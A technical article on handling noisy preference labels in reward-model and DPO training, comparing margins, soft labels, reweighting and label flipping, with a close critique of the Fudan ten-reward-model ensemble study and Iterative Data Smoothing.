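# Adaptive margins, reweighting and label flipping from model-estimated preference strength

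## Preference pairs, reward gaps and the ways to act on them

Preference training comes after a developer has trained a language model to predict text and follow instructions. It adjusts the model using choices that people or other models have made between two responses. Each choice is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, the two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected.

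A preference label shows which response was chosen, but rarely how much better that response is (the preference strength) or how reliable the choice was. Since 2024, many methods have used a model to score both responses and taken the difference between the scores as an estimate of preference strength. The developer then corrects doubtful labels, discards them, or makes some pairs count for more than others. However, the model learned from the same kind of labels, and often from the very same ones, so its mistakes can re-enter training as corrections.

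### Collecting pairs and scoring them

Meta's procedure for its Llama 2 family of open language models is a typical example (*Llama 2*, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, received two responses from two variants of the model, and picked the better one. They made about 1.4 million comparisons over 14 weekly batches. Other datasets use ratings from language models instead of human judgments, including UltraFeedback, a public dataset that many later experiments use. Developers then pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly drawn lower-rated one (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

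People often disagree on these choices. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

To learn from pairs, developers usually train a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. Write Δ for the reward gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a judge prefers the chosen response with probability

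σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

If two responses have a score gap of 0, each is equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 0.5, the higher-scored response has a 62% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 2 it has an 88% chance. Training minimises the average of −log σ(Δ) over all pairs, where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. This makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

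Each pair pushes its own gap upwards with a strength of 1 − σ(Δ), the size of the loss's slope. At a gap of 2, where the model already ranks the pair as the label does, the strength is 0.119. At a gap of −2, where the model scores the rejected response higher, it is 0.881, more than seven times as much. The plain loss therefore pushes hardest on pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label, which is desirable when the label is right but especially harmful when it is wrong.

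### DPO and the implicit reward gap

In the older method, developers first train a reward model, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that score highly. A penalty of strength β discourages the language model from drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy from before preference training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model.

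The derivation starts from a known result: the best possible model under that penalty takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the reward. It equals β times the log of the ratio between the new and the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one subtracts. With π for the trained model's probability of a response and π₀ for the reference model's, what remains is

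Δ = β · [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))].

This is the implicit reward gap. DPO puts it into the same loss, −log σ(Δ), and trains the language model directly.

At the first training step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit gap is zero and every pair has the same weight in the update. Any preference strength measured from later gaps was learned during preference training. The size of a gap also depends on β, so a fixed cut-off for a "small" gap does not carry over from one setup to another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) used a β of 0.1, at which a gap of 0.5 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are about 148 times what they were in the reference model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 0.01, at which the same change in the odds gives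 a gap of only 0.05.

### Five changes to one loss

Suppose an estimator, meaning the model or group of models whose scores or losses are the basis for judging the pairs, has supplied a verdict on a pair. A developer can act on it in five ways, and all five fit into one formula with three adjustable numbers, a weight w, a target t and a margin m:

loss = −w · [t · log σ(Δ − m) + (1 − t) · log σ(m − Δ)].

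The plain loss has w = 1, t = 1 and m = 0. A margin m is the amount by which the gap Δ must exceed zero before the pair counts as well learned. A soft label replaces the definite winner with a target probability t between 0 and 1. Reweighting multiplies the pair's loss by a factor w, and w = 0 drops the pair. Label flipping swaps the chosen and rejected responses, which is equivalent to setting t = 0. The upward push on the gap is w · [t − σ(Δ − m)], which takes the following values for a pair whose gap is currently 0.5.

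| Action | Setting | Push on the gap | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | w = 1, t = 1, m = 0 | 0.378 up | none |
| Margin | m = 1 | 0.622 up | none |
| Soft label | t = 0.7 | 0.078 up | 0.847 |
| Reweighting | w = 0.5 | 0.189 up | none |
| Dropping | w = 0 | 0 | no push at any gap |
| Flipping | t = 0 | 0.622 down | none |

The last column shows how the soft label differs from the other methods. Under the plain loss, the push to widen the gap shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, and adding a margin or a weight doesn't change that. With a soft label of 0.7, the push reaches zero at the gap where the Bradley–Terry probability is exactly 70%, and above that point the pair pushes its own gap back down. A developer who chooses a soft label is therefore also choosing how large the gap should be.

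Margins and weights are easy to confuse, since both can make strong preferences count for more. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared them directly, either subtracting the strength from the reward gap inside the logarithm or multiplying the logarithm by it. With a strength of 3 and a gap of 0.5, the two have similar effects: the margin gives a gradient of magnitude 0.924 with respect to the gap, and the weight gives 1.133. At a gap of 5, the margin still gives 0.119, but the weight gives only 0.020. Weighting therefore makes strong pairs dominate early in training but have little effect later, whereas a margin keeps widening their gaps long after the model has the order right.

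*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that chance swaps the label of every pair with the same probability ε, somewhere below one half. It shows that setting the soft label to 1 − ε gives a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels. Its correction takes (1 − ε) times the loss for the label as given, subtracts ε times the loss for the swapped label, and divides by 1 − 2ε. On average, this equals the clean loss. For the pair with gap 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the corrected push is 1.128 upwards, about fourteen times the soft label's 0.078. The soft label allows for noise by weakening the push from each pair, while the correction strengthens it so that right and wrong labels average out to the clean loss. This requires the noise to be random, and the paper's error bound grows by the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), or 2.5 in this example.

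A single ε for the whole dataset applies equally to doubtful and clear pairs. Methods that estimate preference strength replace it with a separate value for each pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), for instance, each pair has its own estimated probability that its label is swapped. If this probability is below 0.5, the pair trains the model toward the labelled preference. At exactly 0.5 the pair has zero weight, and above 0.5 it trains the model toward the opposite preference. Reweighting, dropping and flipping therefore correspond to different values of the same probability, and which one applies to a pair depends heavily on the estimate.

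### Margins from human ratings

Human annotators rated preference strength before models were used to estimate it. Llama 2's annotators chose between two responses and graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta converted these grades into margins and tried two sets of values: 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, or 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, which is the percentage of test pairs where it scored the chosen response higher.

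| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margin helps on the clearest pairs, but the average gain is only half a point. Without error bars, that is weak support for adding a term to the loss. The margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes, more so with larger margins, and Meta noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

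Meta removed the margin for Llama 3, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Annotators still rated each preference on four levels, but Meta now used the ratings to decide which pairs to drop. It kept pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" for both reward modeling and DPO, and discarded those with similar responses. Lambert noted in 2026 that margin losses never became standard practice.

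Researchers estimate margins with a model mostly because human grades are scarce and uneven. According to Lambert, the common practice is to reduce annotations to a chosen/rejected label. Chittepu and colleagues add that numerical ratings are poorly calibrated, since two annotators who agree on the better response may still give it inconsistent scores. A reward model can produce a gap on a continuous scale for every pair in any dataset, with little effort. However, that gap may not measure the same thing as an annotator's "significantly better".

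### What a small gap can mean

We call a pair difficult if the estimator gives it a small or negative gap, or equivalently a high loss. A pair can be difficult for at least three quite different reasons.

A preference pair may be a near-tie. Llama 2's reward models barely beat chance on pairs that annotators had marked "negligibly better/unsure", and a better model would not help much if the annotators themselves saw little difference between the responses. Meta also found that the share of near-ties rose sharply over successive batches, because the models producing both responses had improved.

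The label may be wrong, which does the most damage if nobody catches it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) deliberately swapped some labels, trained a model on them with plain DPO, and used a separate reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained on clean labels. The reward model preferred the responses of the model trained on swapped labels 45.9% of the time when 10% of the labels were swapped, and 34.5% of the time when 30% were. A result of 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

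Or the chosen response may be better because of a subtle error in the other one that the estimator cannot detect. Gao and colleagues argue for this explanation with an experiment on three sizes of one model family. They ranked pairs from easy to difficult and looked for the share of the data at which performance peaked. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, did best on the easiest 64%, and the largest, with 14 billion, on the easiest 81%. Whether a label is correct doesn't depend on the model's size, so some of the extra pairs presumably contained something worth learning. However, a larger model might also just be less affected by wrong labels.

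The right action depends on which reading is correct. A soft label near 0.5 suits a near-tie, and flipping suits a wrong label. A correct but subtle pair is best left alone, or set aside until the model can learn from it, because flipping it would train the model to prefer the worse response. Flipping a group of pairs reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of them were wrong, a condition that is hard to meet when the group also contains near-ties and correct but subtle pairs.

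The gap alone cannot separate the three. High loss is ambiguous in the same way, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out in discussing a method that gives high-loss pairs less weight. Deliberately corrupted labels make this worse. As the model fits them, honest pairs that conflict with them become harder to fit and can be the ones that look mislabeled.

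### In-sample and held-out estimates

A gap also depends on whether the estimator has already trained on the pair (an in-sample estimate) or not (a held-out estimate). Training pushes every gap towards agreement with its label, even when the label is wrong, so an in-sample gap partly reflects the label itself.

The extreme case comes from work on image and text classification by Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They trained image classifiers for 40 passes over datasets with about 40% wrong labels, until the models reproduced practically all the errors. Flagging every example where the prediction differed from the label then caught only 0–1% of the wrong labels. After two passes, by contrast, the loss still separated right labels from wrong ones well.

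Preference training is usually much shorter. Lambert says reward models are most commonly trained for a single pass to avoid overfitting, so in-sample gaps can still carry information about bad labels. Wang and colleagues, for example, score pairs with ten reward models trained on those same pairs. But in-sample estimates make labels look more trustworthy than they are, and each further pass increases this bias.

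Held-out estimates avoid this but require extra training. Gao and colleagues split the data at random into halves, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the half it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. This adds six training runs on half the data, about as much computing as three full runs, before the main training begins.

Holding a pair out does not remove the effect of annotators' shared habits, however many splits are used. The estimator never saw the pair's label, but it learned from thousands of others that the same annotators produced with the same habits. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a dataset of 400,000 labelled documents and found frequent, consistent errors, which arose because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on such labels learns the mistaken convention and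 predicts it confidently. Automated error detection of this kind works only when most of the labels are correct, and the auditors turned to human review instead. Similarly, if annotators consistently favour longer answers, a reward model will tend to score those answers higher even on held-out pairs, producing large gaps that make the labels look correct.

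## The Fudan study, in which ten reward models vote on each label

Gao and colleagues scored each preference pair with models that had not trained on it. A year earlier, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai had used a simpler method, training ten reward models on a dataset and then scoring the same dataset with all ten. The group used one estimate, the average gap between the two responses' scores, to flip labels, soften them and set margins, which are most of the actions described so far. Wang and colleagues first published the work as a technical report in January 2024. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, followed in November. It kept the estimator, changed the main loss, and added results on a second dataset and two benchmarks.

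### Ten scores for each pair

The main dataset was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 170,000 human comparisons between chatbot responses, covering helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned*, the group mixed all the pairs and split them again into 151,000 for training and 17,000 for validation. It then trained ten reward models on the training pairs, each starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and receiving the data in a different random order.

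If Δ₁ to Δ₁₀ are the ten models' reward gaps for one pair, the group computed their mean and standard deviation:

μ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ₁₀) / 10

s = √( [(Δ₁ − μ)² + … + (Δ₁₀ − μ)²] / 10 )

The mean μ is the estimate of preference strength. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with three pairs.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | Only remarks that this is a tough one | A paragraph of study strategies | −5.86 | 0.75 |
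| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses, as illegal and unethical | Gives an address and warns it may be wrong | 9.16 | 0.99 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, these gaps correspond to probabilities of 0.3%, 50.1% and 99.99% that a judge prefers the chosen response. The group calls the three kinds of pair incorrect, ambiguous and strong. The first label is almost certainly a mistake, and the second pair is a near-tie. The first and third pairs are extreme. When the group sorted the training data into twenty equal parts, the average gap per part ranged only from about −2 to 4.

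Reward models can agree on which response is better and still produce a high standard deviation, because they differ on how much better it is. In two of the three examples, the mean is more than three standard deviations from zero. None of ten numbers can lie further than that from their mean, so all ten models must have scored the study advice above the chosen response, and all ten must have preferred the refusal. The models could have disagreed about which response was better only in the near-tie, which has the smallest standard deviation. Across the whole dataset, the standard deviation is U-shaped, with higher values at both ends. In January, Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that models struggle to reach consensus on strong preferences and serious errors. In these two examples, at least, the models differ only on the size of the preference.

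The standard deviation also measures only how much the models' scores depend on the order of the training data, so an error that all ten models learned from the same labels does not change it. None of the group's losses uses the standard deviation.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign of possible wrong labels. The mean is negative when the ensemble ranks a pair against its label, so 25% is also the ensemble's error rate on its own training data. Wrong labels can raise that rate, and so can a 7-billion-parameter model's failure to make a distinction. On the second dataset, human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, the share was about 15%, and Wang and colleagues concluded that those labels were cleaner. The models may have fit the summary training data more closely, which could explain some of the difference. On validation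 pairs, single reward models misranked about 30% in HH-RLHF and about 27% in the summary data, a gap of three points compared with ten on the training pairs.

### Training on one tenth at a time

Next, the group tested how pairs with different mean gaps contribute to training. It sorted the HH-RLHF training set by mean gap, split it into ten parts of about 15,000 pairs each, and trained a reward model from scratch on each. It then measured how often each model agreed with the validation labels.

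Models trained on either of the two lowest parts did worse than chance. The next two parts, with means around zero, gave about 50% accuracy. The remaining six gave useful models, although the highest part was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which suggests overfitting. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the lowest two parts and trained again, accuracy rose to about the level of normal data. They concluded that these pairs contain valuable information and that their wrong labels had been misleading the model.

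This conclusion doesn't follow, because the way the group chose the pairs would produce the same result whether or not the labels were wrong. A pair lands in the lowest part when its label contradicts the ensemble's ranking, so a new model trained only on such pairs will learn that ranking in reverse. Since the original ranking agrees with about 70% of validation labels, the reversed one should agree with about 30%. Flipping the labels restores the ensemble's ranking, and accuracy goes back up.

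Suppose a reward model has learned only that longer responses are better. In a set of 100 pairs, the label favours the longer response in 70 and the shorter one in 30, and the validation labels split the same way. The model gives a negative gap to all 30 pairs whose label favours the shorter response. Those 30 labels could be correct, or the longer response could be better in all 100 pairs and the 30 labels could be mistakes.

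| | Shorter response really better in 30 pairs | Labels wrong in 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy after training on the 30 as labelled | 30% | 30% |
| Validation accuracy after flipping the 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Flips that correct a label | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Agreement of the flipped model with the true preferences | 70% | 100% |

The first two rows show what the Fudan experiment measured, and they are identical in both columns. In the first column, flipping makes 30 correct labels wrong but still appears to improve the data.

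A related experiment has the same weakness. The group trained models on growing shares of the data, starting with the pairs that had either the lowest or the highest means. Models that started with the lowest needed a large amount of higher-ranked data to recover. Models that started with the highest kept a stable accuracy over long training as long as the negative pairs were left out. Again, one would expect this when the added pairs contradict the ranking that most of the data supports, whatever the reason.

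Only the last two rows of the table distinguish between the possibilities, and measuring them requires labels from a source other than the original annotators or the ensemble.

### GPT-4 as an outside check

The researchers obtained such labels by having GPT-4 label the validation pairs. They sorted the pairs by mean gap, divided them into groups of 500, and counted how often GPT-4's choice matched the original label. The two matched for 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in the group closest to zero, and 95.6% in the highest.

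This is the best evidence in either paper, and it is a held-out test, since the ten models had not trained on the validation pairs. In the lowest group, GPT-4 preferred the rejected response 84% of the time. If its choices are right, flipping that group would correct about five labels for every one it makes wrong. The first column of the invented example cannot fully explain those pairs.

However, those 500 pairs are only the lowest 3% of the validation set, and the group's methods act on many more. Its accuracy curves allow a rough estimate for the rest. When the group tested reward models on the validation set, accuracy ranged from about 66% to 71% against the original labels, 66% to 70% against GPT-4's labels, and 78% to 82% on only the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed.

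Take 69%, 69% and 80% as typical values, and let a be the share of pairs on which GPT-4 and the annotators agree. On every disputed pair, the reward model matches exactly one of the two. The first two accuracies must therefore satisfy

0.69 + 0.69 = 2 · 0.80 · a + (1 − a),

which gives a ≈ 0.63. The reward model misranks 31% of pairs by the original labels. About 13 of those 31 points come from pairs where GPT-4 supports the annotators (20% of 63%), which leaves 18 points where GPT-4 supports the reward model. Flipping every pair with a negative gap would therefore be right about 59% of the time by GPT-4's labels. Other values within the plotted ranges put the figure anywhere from half to three quarters.

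Flipping thus looks fairly safe for pairs with the lowest mean preference strength, but about as likely to add an error as to correct one for pairs just below zero. This supports the group's decision to flip only the lowest 10% of HH-RLHF and the lowest 5% of the summary data, instead of every pair with a negative mean. The cut-off depends on the dataset and the estimator, and flipping failed in later experiments on other data.

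The reward models were equally accurate on the first two versions, so either GPT-4's labels were about as unreliable as the originals, or the models had learned some of the annotators' habits along with their preferences. If the annotators' errors had been random and GPT-4's labels correct, a reward model that had learned the true pattern would have matched GPT-4 clearly better than it matched the annotators.

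The group justifies using GPT-4 in place of human annotators by reporting that GPT-4 agreed with them 91% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. These figures are hard to apply to HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers only 63% of the time. The 91% presumably reflects easier comparisons or more uniform instructions. The group also reports no separate figure for the pairs with negative means, which are the ones that matter here.

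GPT-4 and the ensemble might also favour the same kinds of answers, such as detailed ones. The group sensibly randomised the order of the responses and told GPT-4 to ignore their length, but length may still have had an effect. In the study-advice example, the much longer response is also clearly better, so the example can't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

GPT-4 labelled only validation pairs, but the method flips labels in the training set. The flips are probably more reliable than this check indicates, because training pushes each pair's reward gap to agree with its label. A training pair that still has a gap of −2 is therefore more likely to be mislabelled than a validation pair with the same gap.

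### Disagreements that are not mistakes

Even a reliable judge can make a contested label look wrong when it is not. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people re-examine a sample of HH-RLHF and identified six sources of unreliable labels, only one of which was plain mistakes. In one such mistake, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, but the chosen response talked about board games while the rejected one suggested other activities.

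Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs on which their annotators agreed least, and attributed 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to subjective questions. For example, one annotator may want a direct answer while another prefers a follow-up question. Flipping the label in such a case replaces one person's reasonable choice with the majority's.

Some pairs have no correct label because both responses are bad. Where the annotators agreed that both were bad, the main causes were harmful suggestions in both (39%) and misinformation or irrelevant content in both (36%). The original annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick one. An ensemble will still produce a gap for such a pair, and GPT-4 may well pick a response, but flipping the label doesn't make it more correct.

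Yeh and colleagues sampled contested pairs without looking at reward gaps, so their percentages don't show what share of Fudan's flips falls into each category. The percentages do suggest that GPT-4's single standard is a poor fit for this dataset. GPT-4 was instructed to choose the response that was both more helpful and more harmless, but HH-RLHF has some comparisons about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and a curt refusal can be the right choice for harmlessness but the wrong one for helpfulness.

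### From the mean gap to a loss

The group tried four ways of using μ. The first is to change the labels, either by flipping those of the pairs with the lowest means or by replacing a pair's label with a soft label t. In the papers' smoothing loss, α equals 1 − t, but the reported settings make sense only if α means t. In the November paper, the group used α = 0.8 for the pairs with the strongest preferences and 0.05 or 0.2 for the lowest 10%. If α were 1 − t, these settings would train the model against its clearest labels and leave the most doubtful ones almost intact.

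The adaptive margin contains a more serious misprint. With Δ for the new reward model's gap, both papers give the loss as

−[log σ(Δ) − μ] = −log σ(Δ) + μ.

Since μ is a fixed number for each pair, it vanishes when one takes the gradient, and the model would train exactly as under the plain loss. The form that works has the margin inside the logistic function, as in *Llama 2* and in Lambert's account of it:

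loss = −log σ(Δ − μ).

The group's public repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), has offered reward-model training code since 15 January 2024, but its instructions give a launch command without stating the loss. The experimental results suggest that the group ran the correct form. With the printed formula, margin training and plain training would differ only by chance, but in the summary experiments, the language model tuned with the margin-trained reward model won 65 comparisons and lost 25 against the one tuned with the plain reward model. That gap is hard to explain if the margin had no effect, although it could still be due to chance variation between the two training runs.

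With the margin in the right place, μ can be negative. For the study-advice pair, the loss then requires only that the new model's gap stay above about −5.86, which weakens the wrong label without reversing it. For the refusal, training keeps widening the gap until it is well above 9.16, whereas Meta's largest margin was 3.

A third option is to flip the label first and then add the margin. The flipped study-advice pair presumably gets a margin of +5.86, since flipping a pair also reverses the sign of its mean. The model then learns the flipped preference strongly, whether or not the flip was correct.

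The fourth method, label smoothing using adaptive margin (LSAM), is the main proposal of the November paper. It sets the soft label of every pair to the ensemble's own probability, t = σ(μ):

loss = −[σ(μ) · log σ(Δ) + (1 − σ(μ)) · log σ(−Δ)].

The upward push on the new model's gap Δ is σ(μ) − σ(Δ), where μ is the ensemble's mean gap. It is positive when Δ is below μ, negative when Δ is above μ, and zero only when the two are equal, so the loss for each pair is lowest when Δ equals μ.

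The table gives the push on each of the three example pairs when the new model's gap is zero.

| Method | μ = −5.86 | μ = 0.0027 | μ = 9.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.500 up | 0.500 up | 0.500 up |
| Adaptive margin | 0.003 up | 0.501 up | 1.000 up |
| Flipping the lowest 10% | 0.500 down | 0.500 up | 0.500 up |
| Flipping, then margin | 0.997 down | 0.501 up | 1.000 up |
| LSAM | 0.497 down | 0.001 up | 0.500 up |

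LSAM is the only method in the table that almost ignores the near-tie. Despite its name, it contains no margin, and on the refusal it behaves almost exactly like the plain loss. Once the new model's gap reaches 5, the push is 0.0066 under LSAM and 0.0067 under the plain loss, compared with 0.985 under a real margin of 9.16. Wang and colleagues describe LSAM as encouraging larger score differences for stronger preferences. It does so only in the sense that stronger pairs have a higher ceiling on their score difference, since it never pushes harder than the plain loss.

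LSAM also makes no direct use of the human labels, which influence the new model only through the ten earlier ones. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the signs of both μ and Δ and exchanges the two terms of the loss, so the total is unchanged. LSAM would therefore give the same result if someone deleted all 151,000 labels after training the ensemble.

This is distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of others. It can help even when it corrects no labels, because an average of ten models is usually more stable than any one of them. An improvement from LSAM is therefore weak evidence that the rejected labels were wrong.

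The January report has a different combination, "Soft Label + Margin", which smooths only the pairs with a negative mean and adds a margin to all pairs. The November paper replaces it with LSAM, but the sample responses there are the same as in January and still carry the older name. Some results listed under LSAM may therefore have come from the older loss.

### Training on the full dataset

Training on all the data, where correct and incorrect labels compete, is a more relevant test of these methods. With the plain loss, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose until about 4,500 training steps and then fell on all three versions of the validation set. Adding only the margin gave a similar curve with a smaller fall. Accuracy stayed stable with flipping the lowest 10%, flipping plus margin, and LSAM. Smoothing the lowest 10% with targets of 0.05 or 0.2 worked about as well as flipping it, which is unsurprising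 because targets so close to zero are nearly a full flip.

With 151,000 pairs and 32 pairs per step, one pass over the data takes about 4,700 steps. The plain loss therefore starts to deteriorate at about the point where most developers would stop anyway. The group used reward models from the end of the first pass for reinforcement learning, so stability in later passes cannot explain its final results.

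On the original validation labels, the plain loss reached a higher peak than the methods that flip or smooth labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fitting noise, and point out that the advantage disappears on the two versions of the validation set that use GPT-4's labels. But random errors in the training set cannot help a model predict random errors in a separate validation set. If the higher peak is more than chance, the labels that the group flipped or smoothed followed some regular pattern that also appears in the validation labels. That pattern could be a consistent mistake by the annotators or a distinction that the ensemble missed. GPT-4's labels favour the first explanation, subject to the caveats above. The version restricted to pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators agree adds little evidence, because it leaves out every disputed pair.

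In January, Wang and colleagues qualified their recommendation, writing that flipping and smoothing help "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data". The full-data curves don't test this condition directly, since the same ensemble selects the pairs in every run.

The results for strong and ambiguous pairs were more modest. On the strongest tenth of pairs, a margin helped only slightly, while smoothing and LSAM reduced overfitting. On pairs between the 30th and 40th percentiles, smoothing had almost no effect and a margin helped slightly. The group recommends the adaptive margin for all data. Meta had found that its larger margin reduced accuracy on similar responses, but Fudan's margins avoid that problem by design because they are close to zero on such pairs.

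### Results after reinforcement learning

The group then used each reward model to fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4-turbo compare its responses with those from a model tuned with the plain reward model. Each cell lists wins, losses and ties on 100 prompts. The last column uses news articles, which are outside the training data for the summary task.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
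|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22 / 6 / 72 | 21 / 21 / 58 | 65 / 25 / 10 | 49 / 36 / 15 |
| Flipping | 66 / 10 / 24 | 20 / 20 / 60 | 53 / 42 / 5 | 53 / 35 / 12 |
| Flipping, then margin | 59 / 6 / 35 | 28 / 16 / 56 | 67 / 25 / 8 | 52 / 34 / 14 |
| LSAM | 69 / 7 / 24 | 24 / 16 / 60 | 64 / 28 / 8 | 61 / 34 / 5 |

The gains on harmlessness are large, and flipping alone produces nearly all of them. LSAM's 69 wins are barely distinguishable from flipping's 66 on a sample of this size. Neither method shows a clear gain on helpfulness. LSAM won 24 comparisons and lost 16, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time. Flipping won exactly as many comparisons as it lost.

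For Reddit summaries the order reverses, with the margin doing well and flipping adding little. The group attributes this to lower noise in the summary data, which leaves fewer labels to correct. That is plausible and fits the smaller share of negative mean preference strengths.

Wang and colleagues suggest that label noise is concentrated in pairs about harmful prompts, and that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict during training. Part of the gain could also come from what "harmless" means in this evaluation, because GPT-4-turbo received the same instruction to reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. In one published example, a homeless user writes about wanting to live in a Walmart. The plain model replies that it is an AI and cannot help, which is already harmless. The new model gives a clearly better response, advising against the idea and suggesting local organisations.

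The comparison model may also have been weaker than usual. To expose differences between the reward models, the group removed the penalty that normally keeps a language model close to its reference model. Language models tuned with the plain and margin-only reward models then drifted away rapidly and erratically late in training, while those tuned using the three methods that flip or smooth labels drifted steadily. This is a fair stress test, but with the penalty in place, as in most practical training, the plain reward model would probably have done better and the differences might have been smaller.

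The November paper adds two general benchmarks. In MT-Bench, a language model gives answers to multi-turn questions a grade out of 10. In Arena-Hard, it compares answers to difficult user prompts with the plain model's answers, and a score of 50 means parity. The last column gives the mean length of the Arena-Hard answers.

| Method | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
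| Plain reward model | 5.82 | 50.0 | 338 |
| Adaptive margin | 6.11 | 53.8 | 356 |
| Flipping | 6.22 | 55.2 | 364 |
| Flipping, then margin | 6.27 | 52.0 | 366 |
| LSAM | 6.32 | 55.3 | 386 |

All four methods improve on the plain reward model in both benchmarks. LSAM scores highest, but its lead over flipping is only 0.1 points on Arena-Hard, and its answers are 14% longer than the plain model's. The MT-Bench scores rise in the same order as the answer lengths. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, so length could account for some of the gain. The extra length could also be a by-product of real improvement, since a model that stops giving one-line refusals will write more. Arena-Hard scores don't completely follow answer length, since flipping plus margin gives longer answers than flipping alone but scores lower. A comparison at equal length would have helped to settle how much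 of the gain comes from length.

The label check, two of the three validation sets and the win rates all relied on GPT-4 or GPT-4-turbo. If the GPT-4 models share a preference with the ensemble, these measures will all overstate the benefit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evaluation "may not be stringent", because no clean dataset of human preferences exists. They tested only 7-billion-parameter models, so the study cannot show whether a stronger ensemble would reject fewer correct labels.

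The method requires ten reward-model training runs before the main one, compared with the equivalent of about three full runs for Gao and colleagues' held-out scheme. The group lists this as a limitation but argues in an appendix that the scores become a fixed property of the dataset and can be reused without further computation. It has released all ten models' scores for every HH-RLHF pair, so the argument holds for anyone who trains on that dataset. New preference data would need a new ensemble, although the group suggests reducing the computation by training only a small set of added parameters.

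## Labels revised by the model while it trains (Iterative Data Smoothing and RE-PO)

The Fudan group finished training its ten reward models before using their scores, so each pair kept one fixed estimate throughout the main training run. Scoring the pairs with the model being trained takes less compute because it needs no ensemble. As the model learns, the training code adjusts each pair's label to fit the model's current score, and the model then learns from the adjusted label. However, an early mistake by the model can weaken the label that would have corrected it.

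### Moving each label towards the prediction

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) proposed a simple version of this for reward models in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. They wanted to solve two problems. Reward models tend to get worse on new pairs after about one pass over the data, and a language model optimised too hard against a reward model eventually gets worse by the true measure. Zhu and colleagues trace both problems to comparisons that are rare in the data.

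Their example has three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins that single comparison 27% of the time. Training on the plain loss widens the score gap without limit in favour of whichever response won. So in 27% of such datasets, a fully trained reward model ranks the third response far above the best one.

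Iterative Data Smoothing starts every label at t = 1 in favour of the chosen response. After each pass over the data, it moves the label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

new t = (1 − b) · old t + b · σ(Δ).

The label step b controls how fast the labels move toward the model's predictions. With b = 0 the labels never change, and with b = 1 the prediction would replace the label after one pass. Zhu and colleagues used b = 0.7 in their language-model experiments. The Fudan group's LSAM also trains on soft labels but never updates them.

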